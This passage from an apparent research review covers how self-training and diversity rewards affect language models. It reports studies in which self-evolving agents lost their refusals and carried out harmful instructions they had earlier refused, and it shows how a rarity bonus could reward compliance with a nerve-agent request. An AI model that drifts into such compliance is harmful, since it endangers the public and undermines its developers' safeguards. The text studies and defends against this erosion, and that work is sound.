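One experiment compared EVOL-RL with TTRL, the majority-vote method, by training Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024 problems without their answers. Before training, the model solved 30.0% of the AIME 2025 problems, which were not used in training, within 16 attempts. TTRL lowered this to 18.5% and EVOL-RL raised it to 42.0%. Pass@1 was 4.6% with TTRL and 17.1% with EVOL-RL. Across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 percentage points at one attempt and 11.8 at 16.

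Under this formula, a minority answer receives at most −0.5 and a winning answer at least 0.5. The novelty score mainly spreads credit among different ways of reaching the same answer, so minority answers depend more on the other two components. The most important component varied with the training data. After training on MATH-500, removing the novelty score lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. After training on AIME 2024 itself, the loosened limit mattered more.

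DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), also rewards quality and diversity together. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, its pass@1 was higher than GRPO's by 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. Its pass@128 was higher by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

A rarity bonus rewards uncommon answers directly. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed a version in which a response earns

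r = (1 if its answer won the vote, otherwise 0) + c · log(G/N),

where G is the number of responses in the group, N is the number that share its answer and c is the strength of the bonus. If seven of eight responses agree, each of them earns 1 + c·log(8/7) and the lone dissenter earns c·log 8. The dissenter earns more when c exceeds 1/log 7, or 0.514. The minority reward in TTRL-Guard required a quarter of the votes, but this bonus is largest for an answer that appears only once.

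### Three regimes of exploration

Hwang and Hwang use "exploration" for any term that keeps probability spread over many answers, and they asked how strong it must be. Their simplest case has n possible answers, a reward for agreeing with other samples, and a term of strength c that pulls all the answers towards equal probability. They found three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, almost every run collapses onto the answer that started in the lead.
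- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), every run ends with all answers equally likely.
- In between, either can happen, depending on the starting probabilities.

With ten answers, the boundaries between regimes are at strengths of 0.1 and 0.278. If the leading answer starts at 30% and the others share the rest equally, a strength of 0.233 is enough to keep it from taking over. If it starts at 50% or more, the strength has to exceed 0.278. Exploration therefore needs the least strength early in training. Above 0.278, it also erases all the information learned in training about which answer is better.

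A diversity bonus with the same coefficient can succeed or fail depending on whether the developer adds it before or after GRPO scales the rewards. GRPO takes the difference between each response's reward and the group average, then divides it by the spread of the group's rewards. When nearly all the responses in a group agree, the spread is small, so the division greatly enlarges the reward for agreeing. The division also enlarges a bonus added beforehand, but one added afterwards has to be two to three times as strong.

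Hwang and Hwang tested this prediction on 128 MATH-500 problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of eight. They chose the problems so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to 2% or less in all six runs. Adding it after the division left 62% to 77% collapsed.

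The successful bonus raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, when each question has its own adjustable scores, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes the order of the answers, so it can keep a correct minority answer in the samples but cannot make it the majority answer.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Some training methods use pairs of responses instead of numerical rewards. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each pair has a chosen and a rejected response, and the loss raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Developers commonly choose the highest-scoring response and reject the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the loss and change the selection:

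chosen = the most unusual response with r ≥ r_max − ρ · (r_max − r_min),

rejected = the most common response with r ≤ r_min + ρ · (r_max − r_min).

ρ sets how close a response's score must be to the best or worst score. A response can count as "unusual" if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains infrequent words, or if another model rates it as different.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Training with a new rule for selecting preference pairs produced up to 45.6% more variety than DPO when both methods generated new pairs throughout training, and up to 30% more than the original model. In a story task, the new rule increased diversity by 74.6% with similar quality ratings.

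Because of the threshold, a small difference in score can decide whether a rare response is chosen. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 25%, a dissenting diagnosis that scores 8 is likely to be chosen whenever it appears, while one that scores 7 never is. The rule seldom rejects a low-scoring rare response, because it rejects the most common bad response instead. This protects unusual mistakes as well as unpopular dissents.

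*DIVE* (2025) applies a similar idea to repeated self-improvement. To keep out poor responses, it first discards those whose content is very far from that of the rest. This step could easily remove a dissenting diagnosis. *DIVE* then picks the most varied set from what remains.

### Hard problems that drop out of the data

When a verifier accepts none of the samples for a prompt, the prompt drops out of the training set. If a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its samples and the developer draws eight samples, there is an 85% chance that the problem will be dropped. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) call the gradual loss of such cases tail narrowing. Their self-generated data contained fewer hard problems, shorter solutions and more predictable text than the original data.

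Drawing more samples helps, but even with 64, there is a 27% chance that none of them solves the 2% problem. Ding and colleagues instead gave the model hints on every problem for which fewer than half of its samples were correct. The hint was the correct answer, a full written solution, feedback from a stronger model, or the first steps of a solution. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B. The first accuracy column is the average over tests from the datasets used in training, and the second is the average over tests from other mathematics datasets.

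| Method | Samples drawn | Training problems solved | Accuracy, same datasets | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only | None | – | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| 8 samples per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% | 39.1% |
| Up to 64 extra on hard problems | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% | 38.3% |
| Up to 128 extra on hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Hint: correct answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
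| Hint: full solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| Hint: feedback | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| Hint: first steps | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% | 41.3% |

Giving the model hints worked better than brute-force sampling and required far fewer samples. Giving it full solutions solved the most training problems but did not produce the best model. The model tended to skip steps when it wrote its own version of a solution, and the next model was then trained on these shortened versions.

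Hints bring in outside information, as did the labeller that Amin and colleagues used, because somebody has to supply a solution or a stronger model. Hints also work only on prompts already in the set.

Huang and colleagues' method, Mesh Learning, also varies the prompts. Before training, another model lists several solution methods for each problem. The model in training then tries each method in a separate group of samples, and an extra term in the loss balances progress across methods so that none dominates. Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over strong alternatives for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models. Mesh Learning comes closest of the methods in this family to protecting a particular rare response, because a developer could add the dissenting diagnosis to the list, but this protection doesn't extend to unlisted responses.

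### Where post-training loses diversity

A diversity term in reinforcement learning may come too late. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output diversity in 13 published versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks and used a network that turns sentences into vectors to compute how far apart the outputs were in meaning. The Think versions reason before answering, the Instruct versions answer directly, and the RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

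| Versions | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think versions lost most of their diversity when they trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two other models. The Instruct versions started from that narrowed model and regained some of it by training on data from more sources. If a developer adds a KL penalty only at the last stage, the frozen copy it uses is the already narrowed model, so the penalty preserves only the remaining diversity. These comparisons are observational because the versions differ in several ways. The models also learned from other models' outputs rather than repeatedly from their own.

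Some of the lost diversity was among incorrect outputs. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a test of short programs. Most of the decline on the programs therefore came from a narrower range of errors.

### Variety without the required behaviour

Whether a model's output counts as more or less diverse can depend on the measure. On a story-writing task, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think model used many different phrases to tell similar stories.

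The same thing can happen to a single required behaviour. A model that gives the usual diagnosis 95% of the time and dissents 5% of the time, with one fixed wording for each, has an entropy of 0.20. If it stops dissenting and gives the usual diagnosis in two equally common wordings, its entropy rises to 0.69, so an entropy bonus would reward the change. Measuring the diversity of meanings or final answers would catch this case, but a gain in one kind of variety could still offset a loss in another. For example, adding three diagnoses that nobody needs could outweigh losing one that a patient needs.

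Rewarding diversity can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The model should refuse the nerve-agent request every time, so the rare response is compliance. Suppose seven of eight samples refuse and one complies. With the rarity bonus of 0.6 that prevented collapse in mathematics, each refusal gets a reward of 1.08 and the compliant reply gets 1.25, so training makes compliance more likely. An entropy bonus also discourages near certainty. A developer who uses these objectives has to identify the prompts on which the model should always do the same thing and exclude them.

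Rewarding diversity can also favour rare errors. With two answers and a large group, the 0.6 bonus favours whichever answer has less than about 16% of the samples, whether it is an insight or an arithmetic slip. Developers can limit this damage by rewarding variety only among outputs that a verifier accepts. Zhou and colleagues prove that when correctness is known and the diversity term is small enough, the best possible model produces only correct outputs and gives some probability to every distinct type of correct solution. In an experiment that used the true answers as the verifier, adding all three parts of EVOL-RL to GRPO raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025. The result would carry over to dissenting diagnoses only if the verifier accepted the warranted ones.

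### Keeping material for later selection

Supporters of these methods can reply that a diversity objective only has to preserve enough alternatives for a later check to find the valuable response; it doesn't have to identify that response itself. If dissenting responses stay at 2% of the model's output instead of falling to 0.1%, the chance that 64 samples include at least one is 73% instead of 6%.

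Zhou and colleagues offer direct evidence for this. They measured the share of problems with a wrong majority answer for which at least one minority response was correct. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. The set of problems with a wrong majority answer changes during training, so the two figures for each method don't cover exactly the same problems, but the gap between the methods is large.

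Hwang and Hwang also used a separate model to choose the best of 32 samples. Its choice was correct on 56.9% of the problems when the samples came from a model trained with the rarity bonus, 52.6% when they came from one trained without it, and 60.3% when they came from the untrained model. In that experiment, keeping the old model would have preserved more useful material than training a new one either way. By contrast, training with EVOL-RL raised pass@16 on AIME 2025 well above the untrained model's.

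The reply also depends on the later check, since a majority vote would discard the 2% dissent again.

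## Training several specialised models instead of one

In a single model, a rare response competes with more common ones every time developers select training examples. Developers can instead train several copies of one base model on different data, so that a behaviour that is rare overall becomes common in one copy. Suppose one clinic's records support the dissenting diagnosis far more often than records elsewhere. A copy trained on them might give that diagnosis in 60% of its samples, and the diagnosis would then win 73% of majority votes over nine samples. In a model that gives it in 5% of samples, it would win about one such vote in 30,000.

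Specialising does not by itself reduce sampling loss. Suppose developers divide the 1,000 examples from the earlier calculation equally among four models and give all five examples of the required behaviour to one of them. The behaviour's share of that model's training data rises from 0.5% to 2%. But if each model generates 250 new examples per generation, the specialist still produces only five examples of the behaviour on average, and the chance of losing it within ten generations stays at about 42%. If each model generates 1,000 examples, the specialist produces 20 on average and the chance falls to 3%, but it would be the same for a single unspecialised model that generated 4,000 examples.

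Any advantage therefore has to come from selection and interference. In a specialised model, the behaviour competes with fewer other behaviours, and there is less unrelated training to change the model's weights.

### Generators, critics and debate

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, make six copies of one language model, three of them "generators" and three "critics". One round of training works as follows:

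1. Each generator answers a question independently.
2. A language model summarises the answers for the critics, and each critic writes a revised answer.
3. The most common revised answer becomes the label. The official answer plays no part.
4. Each generator trains on its own answers that match the label.
5. Each critic trains on exchanges that ended with the label. A fixed proportion of these began with a different answer, so that the critic learns to correct mistakes.

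For example, the generators might answer 12, 12 and 15, and all three critics might give 12 as their final answer. The two generators that answered 12 then each gain a training example. The third generator gains none, but the third critic gains an example of correcting 15 to 12. Because each model has its own dataset, the copies gradually become more different from one another.

Training used 500 problems from the three easiest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and testing used 500 others. The table shows the accuracy of the final vote in percent, except in the first row, which shows the accuracy of one model answering alone.

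| System | Phi-3 (4 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| Debate among untrained copies | 53.4 | 18.2 |
| Debate among copies of one fine-tuned model | 56.8 | 19.2 |
| Specialised models, one training round | 58.8 | 22.5 |
| Specialised models, five training rounds | 66.0 | 28.2 |

After one training round, the specialised models' lead over a single fine-tuned model could be chance, because the standard errors are about two percentage points. The later rounds are better evidence, since the single model stopped improving after the first round and then got worse, while the specialised models kept improving through the fifth.

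Specialised generators sometimes needed trained critics to outperform a single fine-tuned model. With GPT-3.5, they scored 50.8% without trained critics and 60.6% with them, compared with 56.8% for the single model. Separate weights also helped. Giving one Llama 3 model a different prompt label for each role avoids the need for separate copies, but this version scored only 50.8%, about the same as ordinary debate, while separately trained copies scored 57.4%.

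### Different routes to the agreed answer

Subramaniam and colleagues use a small mathematical model to explain why the copies specialise. A copy's skill on each of three topics is the share of questions it answers correctly. Each round of training on correct answers multiplies each skill s by 1 + s, and the three skills are then rescaled to sum to one because each copy's capacity is limited. A copy that happens to start at 36%, 32% and 32% reaches 42% on its best topic after five rounds and 62% after ten.

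Chance decides which copy specialises in which topic. With three copies and three equally likely topics, there is a 30% chance that no copy specialises in a given topic. A topic on which every copy starts out weak fares worse. If each copy starts with skills of 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%, the weakest skill falls to 3.6% in every copy after one round. This kind of specialisation therefore doesn't protect a weak behaviour unless developers assign it to one of the models.

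The selection rule also makes rare behaviours harder to preserve. Every dataset includes only responses that match the majority answer, so minority answers drop out of the training data. The method does preserve different ways of reaching the majority answer. One of the paper's diversity measures compares only responses that reached that answer, and over the rounds it held steady with specialised models but fell sharply with a single model.

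However, training only on majority answers did not remove all disagreement between the models within five rounds. Subramaniam and colleagues also measured how often a model's final answer differed from the vote on the test problems. This share stayed roughly constant with specialised models and dropped with a single one. Disagreement probably remained because models with different weights still make different mistakes on new problems. But each of these problems has one correct answer, so when two models disagree, at least one is wrong. The measure doesn't show whether any correct minority answer survived.

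### Dividing the data among up to 16 models

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, followed groups of models for longer. They divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m, the model that Shumailov and colleagues had used, and did the same with GPT-2. In each of ten rounds, every model trained on its part and generated continuations of human text by beam search. The researchers then pooled the group's output, shuffled it and divided it equally among the models again. Every group had the same total amount of text, so each model in a group of 16 trained on a sixteenth of it.

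Hodel and West compared the groups by perplexity on real articles, averaged over the models and over all rounds so far. A single model did best over the first three rounds with OPT-125m and over the first two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. When they extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. With OPT-350m, a larger model, 16 did best over ten rounds. The 16 small models started with high perplexity because each had so little text to learn from, but they improved later, while the single model deteriorated. Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text in every round narrowed the gaps between the groups but hardly changed the best number of models.

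In the counting example, training four models instead of one would not help. If the five examples are divided among the models at random, each model gets 1.25 on average and has a 24% chance of getting none. Together, the four models still write about five new examples per generation, so the risk that all four lose the behaviour is the same as the risk that a single model would.

Hodel and West suggest that the value of training text depends on what the model already represents, so a model's own output adds little, but another model's output may restore something it has lost. The smaller datasets may also help, because a model that trains on less generated text suffers less damage once that text has become harmful. Hodel and West accept that this contributes, but their follow-up experiments indicate that differences between models also matter. Adding more models of the same kind did not prevent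 collapse, and OPT-125m paired with GPT-2 did better than two models of the same family.

Like Shumailov and colleagues, Hodel and West measured average perplexity and did not track any specific behaviour. The spread of perplexities across passages was wider in larger groups of models, but it narrowed between the first round and the last in every group, even with 16 models.

The reshuffling also prevented any model from keeping its own subject. In a smaller test that came closer to real specialisation, one model was trained on Wikipedia articles and another on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly newspaper text, and each was tested on passages from its own source. From the first round on, these two had lower perplexity than a single model trained and tested on both. For a rare behaviour, this advantage depends on sending each prompt to the right specialist.

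### Models that label each other's answers

In *Co-RL*, two language models with separate weights exchange labels instead of text. Each model writes 12 answers to a question, and its majority answer becomes the label for the other model's answers, so neither model can earn a reward just by agreeing with itself.

For a question with two possible answers, let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that models A and B give the dissenting one. If they learn at the same rate,

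dp_A/dt = q(p_A) · (2V(p_B) − 1),

where V(p_B) is the chance that dissent wins model B's vote and q is always positive. The same equation holds for model B with the letters exchanged. Dissent therefore grows in model A whenever model B's vote is likely to favour it, however rare it is in A. The paper proves that both models end up always dissenting if p_A + p_B starts above 1, and never dissenting if it starts below 1.

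Mutual labelling, where each model trains on the other's votes, can preserve a correct answer that one model rarely gives. Suppose the correct answer has a 90% share in one model and a 20% share in the other. If each model trained on its own votes, the second would lose the answer, but with mutual labelling both end up always giving it.

Mutual labelling can also destroy what a specialist has preserved. If the specialist gives the dissenting answer in 70% of its samples and its partner does so in 20%, the shares sum to less than 1 and both models lose that answer. The specialist would have kept it by training on its own votes. With a partner that gives the answer in only 5% of samples, the specialist would have to start above 95% to keep it. In theory, the two models always end up agreeing, except in the unstable case where their shares sum to exactly 1.

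The models did not fully agree in the experiments. The most diverse version paired a Qwen model with a Llama model and trained one of them on rephrased questions. At the end of training, their majority answers agreed on 60.4% of questions on average. Across four models, average scores on seven benchmarks rose by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points during training. The final scores were 0.8 to 3.4 points higher than with TTRL, in which each model trains on its own majority answers.

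Training two models takes twice as much compute as training one, so the paper also compares pairs trained together with pairs trained separately by TTRL. When each pair voted with eight answers in total, the pairs trained together scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher. Exchanging labels therefore helps beyond the effect of the extra compute. As in the other voting experiments, none of the benchmarks measured refusals or warranted dissent.

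### Errors inherited from a common ancestor

How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. *Co-RL* compared pairs of models on 500 MATH problems before any reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B with four partners.

| Partner | Exactly one model is correct | Both give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, sampled again | 19.0% | 5.2% |
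| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 1.8% |

If exactly one of two models is correct, it can in principle correct the other, but comparing their answers can't expose an error they share. The Llama model offers more opportunities for correction than the Qwen models and makes the same mistakes less often. Models from the same family also stayed more alike during training. When both models had the same questions, their majority answers agreed 79.8% of the time at the end of training for pairs from one family and 68.4% for pairs from different families.

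Training with the Llama model instead of the smaller Qwen2.5 model improved accuracy less than one might expect from these differences. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 50.4% before training to 57.4% with the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 58.2% with the Llama model.

All six models in Multiagent Finetuning start from one base model, so at first they differ only in their roles and in the random variation of their samples. If the base model no longer produces the dissenting diagnosis, none of its copies will, and exchanging answers cannot bring it back. Developers would need a model from another family or data that contain the diagnosis. If the base model still reliably shows a refusal, every copy inherits it, but each can then lose it through its own further training.

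### Which model receives the request

A specialised model is most useful for rare responses. Developers can keep a model whose diagnoses often differ from the usual ones and use it for a second opinion on difficult cases, without changing the model that gives the usual diagnoses. They can save both diagnoses without first deciding which is right.

Dividing the training data between specialised models can leave some of them without examples of a refusal they need to learn. If only one of four models is trained on the examples of refusing nerve-agent requests, and requests are assigned to models at random, three quarters of nerve-agent requests will go to models that had no such examples in their specialised training. A router, a program that chooses a model for each prompt, could send these requests to the right model, but it might miss a disguised one. It is safer to give every model all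 the refusal examples, which adds little training data because there are few of them. The models can still specialise by training on different parts of the remaining data.

Subramaniam and colleagues describe their method as substantially more expensive than fine-tuning one model, both in training and in use. Their experiments with open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters used four data-centre GPUs and 120 to 240 gigabytes of GPU memory. Each question also needs answers from three generators and three critics, as well as the summaries between them. Many developers would therefore want to combine the specialists into one model, or at least combine their answers into one, and how they do this determines whether the rare behaviour survives.

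### Merging the models again

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine the specialists' answers, but it can discard the rare behaviours they preserved. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined 1,754 debates among three models from different vendors. The models split two to one in 686 debates, and the dissenter was right in 175 of those (25.5%). The dissenter was right least often on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to (14.0%), and most often on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (47.0%).

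Always siding with the dissenter would be worse than voting on most of these tests, so the paper tries to predict from features of the debate when to overturn the majority. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) intervenes before the vote by passing on the responses that differ most from one another and from the majority. This gives a minority answer a better chance of reaching the other models, but it can still lose the vote.

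Developers can also average the models' weights, which produces one model of the original size. Suppose six models were trained from the same starting model, and only one learned a certain behaviour, through a change of Δ in one weight. If that weight didn't change in the other five, it changes by only Δ/6 in the averaged model, compared with the full Δ if it had changed by Δ in all six. A network's output isn't proportional to its weights, so this calculation doesn't show exactly how much of the behaviour will remain, but it suggests why behaviour that only one model has learned is especially likely to be lost.

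*Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) tested this with six copies of BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Each copy also learned an artificial shortcut, such as choosing the verdict according to which of two special tokens appeared in the review. Every copy used its shortcut with more than 95% accuracy. The model made by averaging all six had near-chance accuracy on the shortcuts, but judged ordinary reviews better than the individual copies did.

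In another test, two models shared one shortcut, and each had another that the other model lacked. Averaging their weights preserved the shared shortcut with a small loss, but mostly erased the other two. Zaman and colleagues recommend averaging as a way to remove biases and memorised private data, but the same forgetting would be harmful for a rare behaviour that developers need to keep. When the researchers trained one model on all six datasets together, it forgot only a few of the shortcuts. Combining the specialists' data thus kept far more of their separate behaviours than averaging their weights did.

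The effect also appears in image models. In *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) added small patches to photographs. Each patch was either coloured or noisy and revealed what the photograph showed. One model learned to read the coloured patches and another the noisy ones, both with over 98.5% accuracy. Blending the two models' weights quickly destroyed the ability to read either kind of patch but preserved the ability to recognise photographs without patches. Blending earlier and later versions of one model, which had learned the two kinds in sequence, preserved more than blending models trained in parallel, but the ability to read each kind of patch still declined rapidly.

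These shortcuts and patches are much simpler than a refusal or a medical judgment, and Hess and colleagues note that larger models and more realistic tasks still need testing. The evidence is more encouraging for behaviours that the ancestor already had. In *MergeBench* (2025), merged language models kept more of the base model's general abilities than a single model trained on all the specialised tasks, especially when the merging method kept their weights close to the base model's. Averaging might therefore restore a refusal that some specialists had weakened, but a disposition that only one specialist acquired would need different treatment. Before merging, the method in *Twin-Merging* (2024) separates the weights that hold shared knowledge from those that hold knowledge exclusive to one task.

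Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of others, can preserve a minority answer if developers keep all the outputs. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest distilling the whole debate into one model to save costs, but did not test this. Suppose four models each write 250 answers to the medical question. The specialist dissents in 60% of its answers, and the other three always give the usual diagnosis. That makes 150 dissents in 1,000 answers, so a new model that learns these frequencies dissents 15% of the time. If developers take one answer from each model and keep only the most common, they discard every dissent, because it never has more than one vote in four, and the new model does not learn it.

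Keeping all the outputs would be a mistake when the right response is a refusal. If only one of the four models refuses the nerve-agent request, a model trained on their pooled answers refuses 25% of the time. For that prompt, developers should use only the outputs of the model that refuses, which requires them to know in advance that refusing is right.

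## Holding refusals and other known behaviours in place

When developers know in advance which behaviour a model must keep, they can protect it directly instead of relying on general variety. Refusing harmful requests is the best-measured example. Researchers have public collections of such requests and classifiers that label each reply as safe or unsafe, so they can compare a model before and after self-training. Harmful requests are usually rare, as in the nerve-agent example.

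### How much refusal self-training removes

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested published models from three self-training methods. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding tasks and solves them, and a program checks the answers. AgentGen trains a model on planning tasks set in environments invented by a language model. SEAgent trains a model to operate a computer, using new tasks based on its recent failures. Every Absolute Zero and AgentGen model gave fewer safe responses after self-training. SEAgent became less safe in most categories of risk. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites.

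Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 200 training steps, tested the models every ten steps, and found that the share of safe responses fell gradually. It fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, which suggests interference loss. However, some of these runs started from base models, which have had little or no training as assistants, so refusal was not yet firmly established.

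In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) took three small models that already refused reliably and trained them for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, the method that combines majority voting with a novelty reward. They tested the models on 520 harmful requests. With EVOL-RL, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. Absolute Zero produced similar losses. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps, while scores on reasoning tests rose.

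Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether their EVOL-RL runs included the novelty reward. They write the method's objective as plain GRPO and never mention novelty, but they also say they used the original training configurations. The result therefore can't show whether rewarding diversity weakens or protects refusal. Absolute Zero rewards tasks for being learnable and answers for being correct, and its models lost about as much of their refusal behaviour, so the loss can happen without a novelty reward. If the EVOL-RL runs included one, it encouraged varied solutions to mathematics problems but didn't keep refusal in place.

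### Replaying examples of refusal

Replay means mixing stored examples of a behaviour into later training. Developers can also oversample these examples, which means including them more often than they occur naturally. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for nerve-agent instructions, a training set of 5,500 examples that includes 500 stored refusals raises the share of these refusals from 0.01% to 9%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this ratio over three rounds of training, in which Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B learned to write code, summarise German text and answer science questions, in varying order. The experiment tested whether replay protects refusal through a series of different updates, but it was not self-training, because the data came from existing datasets rather than the models themselves. Without protection, both models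 complied with more harmful requests after training than before, regardless of task order.

The protected runs added the same 500 stored examples to each task's 5,000 examples. Of the stored examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer. On average, replay lowered Mistral's rate of harmful compliance to 51.1 percentage points below that of the starting model. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking requests by 53.4 points. Scores on the three tasks stayed about the same, so they did not reflect the large increase in refusals of harmless requests.

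Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of request occurs and how much harm it can do. Suppose that out of 10,000 prompts, one is dangerous and 100 are harmless but look suspicious. At the rates for Mistral, replay would have about an even chance of preventing a harmful answer and would cause 53 wrongful refusals. A developer might accept that to prevent answers about nerve agents, but not to prevent minor rudeness.

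*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found the same trade-off without retraining. When agents stored only their refusals as experience for later tasks, they became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks.

Some methods change which examples they replay as training proceeds. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps a pool of attacks that succeeded against the model. It replays those that still succeed and those it has rarely replayed, and drops those that the model now handles safely. This directs training towards current weaknesses, but later training on other subjects can erode refusals that the model has already mastered. To hold refusals in place over many generations, developers would also need to replay a permanent set of attacks that the model already handles safely.

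### Adding a safety reward

In reinforcement learning, developers can add a score for safe behaviour to the reward for solving the task:

total reward = task reward + λ · safety reward,

where λ sets the importance of safety. A separate model usually assigns the safety score. The model in training writes its own replies, so nobody has to supply examples of refusal, but the training prompts still have to include requests that call for one.

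This matters with GRPO because only score differences within a group of responses affect the model. If all eight responses to an algebra problem are equally safe, the safety score cancels out. If seven responses to a harmful request refuse and one complies, the safety score makes compliance less likely.

This correction happens more often as the behaviour weakens. A model that refuses 99% of the time complies at least once in 8% of groups of eight responses, and a model that refuses 90% of the time does so in 57%. A safety reward can therefore counter gradual interference if harmful requests appear often enough. Developers also need to include harmless requests and lower the reward for refusing them, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get the full safety score.

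### Penalising distance from the original model

A KL penalty also protects refusals only on the prompts where developers apply it. Like the average loss, the average KL divergence over all prompts barely changes when a model loses a refusal that is rarely needed. If the training prompts contain only mathematics, the lost refusal adds nothing to the penalty. Developers can solve this by measuring the KL divergence on a separate set of harmful requests.

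Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a penalty of this kind on the same 500 stored examples. Their full loss is

L = L_task + β · L_replay + α · L_match.

L_replay trains the model to reproduce the stored answers. L_match is the average squared difference between the new and original models' logits on the stored answers. Logits are the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four versions: no protection, replay alone, matching alone, and both.

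Matching alone kept Mistral close to the starting model, with harmful compliance 5.4 points lower and wrongful refusals 5.1 points higher. Relative to that model, both methods added about one point of wrongful refusals for each point of harmful compliance they removed. The two methods differed in the same way on Llama. Combining them led to fewer wrongful refusals than replay alone, but on Mistral it also reduced harmful compliance by less.

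Matching is better when the starting model already behaves as required. Replay lowered Mistral's harmful compliance by 51.1 points on average, so Mistral must have complied with more than half of the harmful test requests at the start. Matching the original model preserves such failures along with its refusals, while replay can teach refusals that the original lacked.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes a version that needs only eight harmful requests, for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own code. Before training, the company records the original model's response probabilities on the eight requests. During training, one term in the loss keeps the model close to those probabilities, and another teaches it a complete refusal, word by word. The same eight requests are used for every model and every customer. Using so few is inexpensive, but it protects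 other refusals only as far as the model generalises from these eight.

### Anchoring the features behind refusal

Liu and colleagues propose holding in place part of the model's internal computation instead of its answers. They use transcoders, auxiliary networks that break down the activity of a model's layers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they calculate

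attribution = activation × (∂ log P(refusal) / ∂ activation).

The second factor is how fast the log-probability of refusing rises as the feature becomes more active. If a feature has an activation of 2 and that rate is 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. Features whose average attribution over harmful requests exceeds a threshold form the "safety circuit". Liu and colleagues traced circuits with 1,429 requests from three datasets and kept the features common to all three. The circuit contained 1.2% to 1.8% of the features, depending on the model.

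To check that these features affect refusal, the researchers changed the features' activations and tested the models on the 520 requests they had not used for tracing. Switching off the circuit in the Llama model lowered its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing an equal number of randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. The circuit therefore contributes a great deal to refusal, but the model can still refuse requests without it.

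During self-training, circuit anchoring penalises changes in these features. The anchoring loss is

L_anchor = E_x [ Σ KL( f₀(x) ‖ f(x) ) ],

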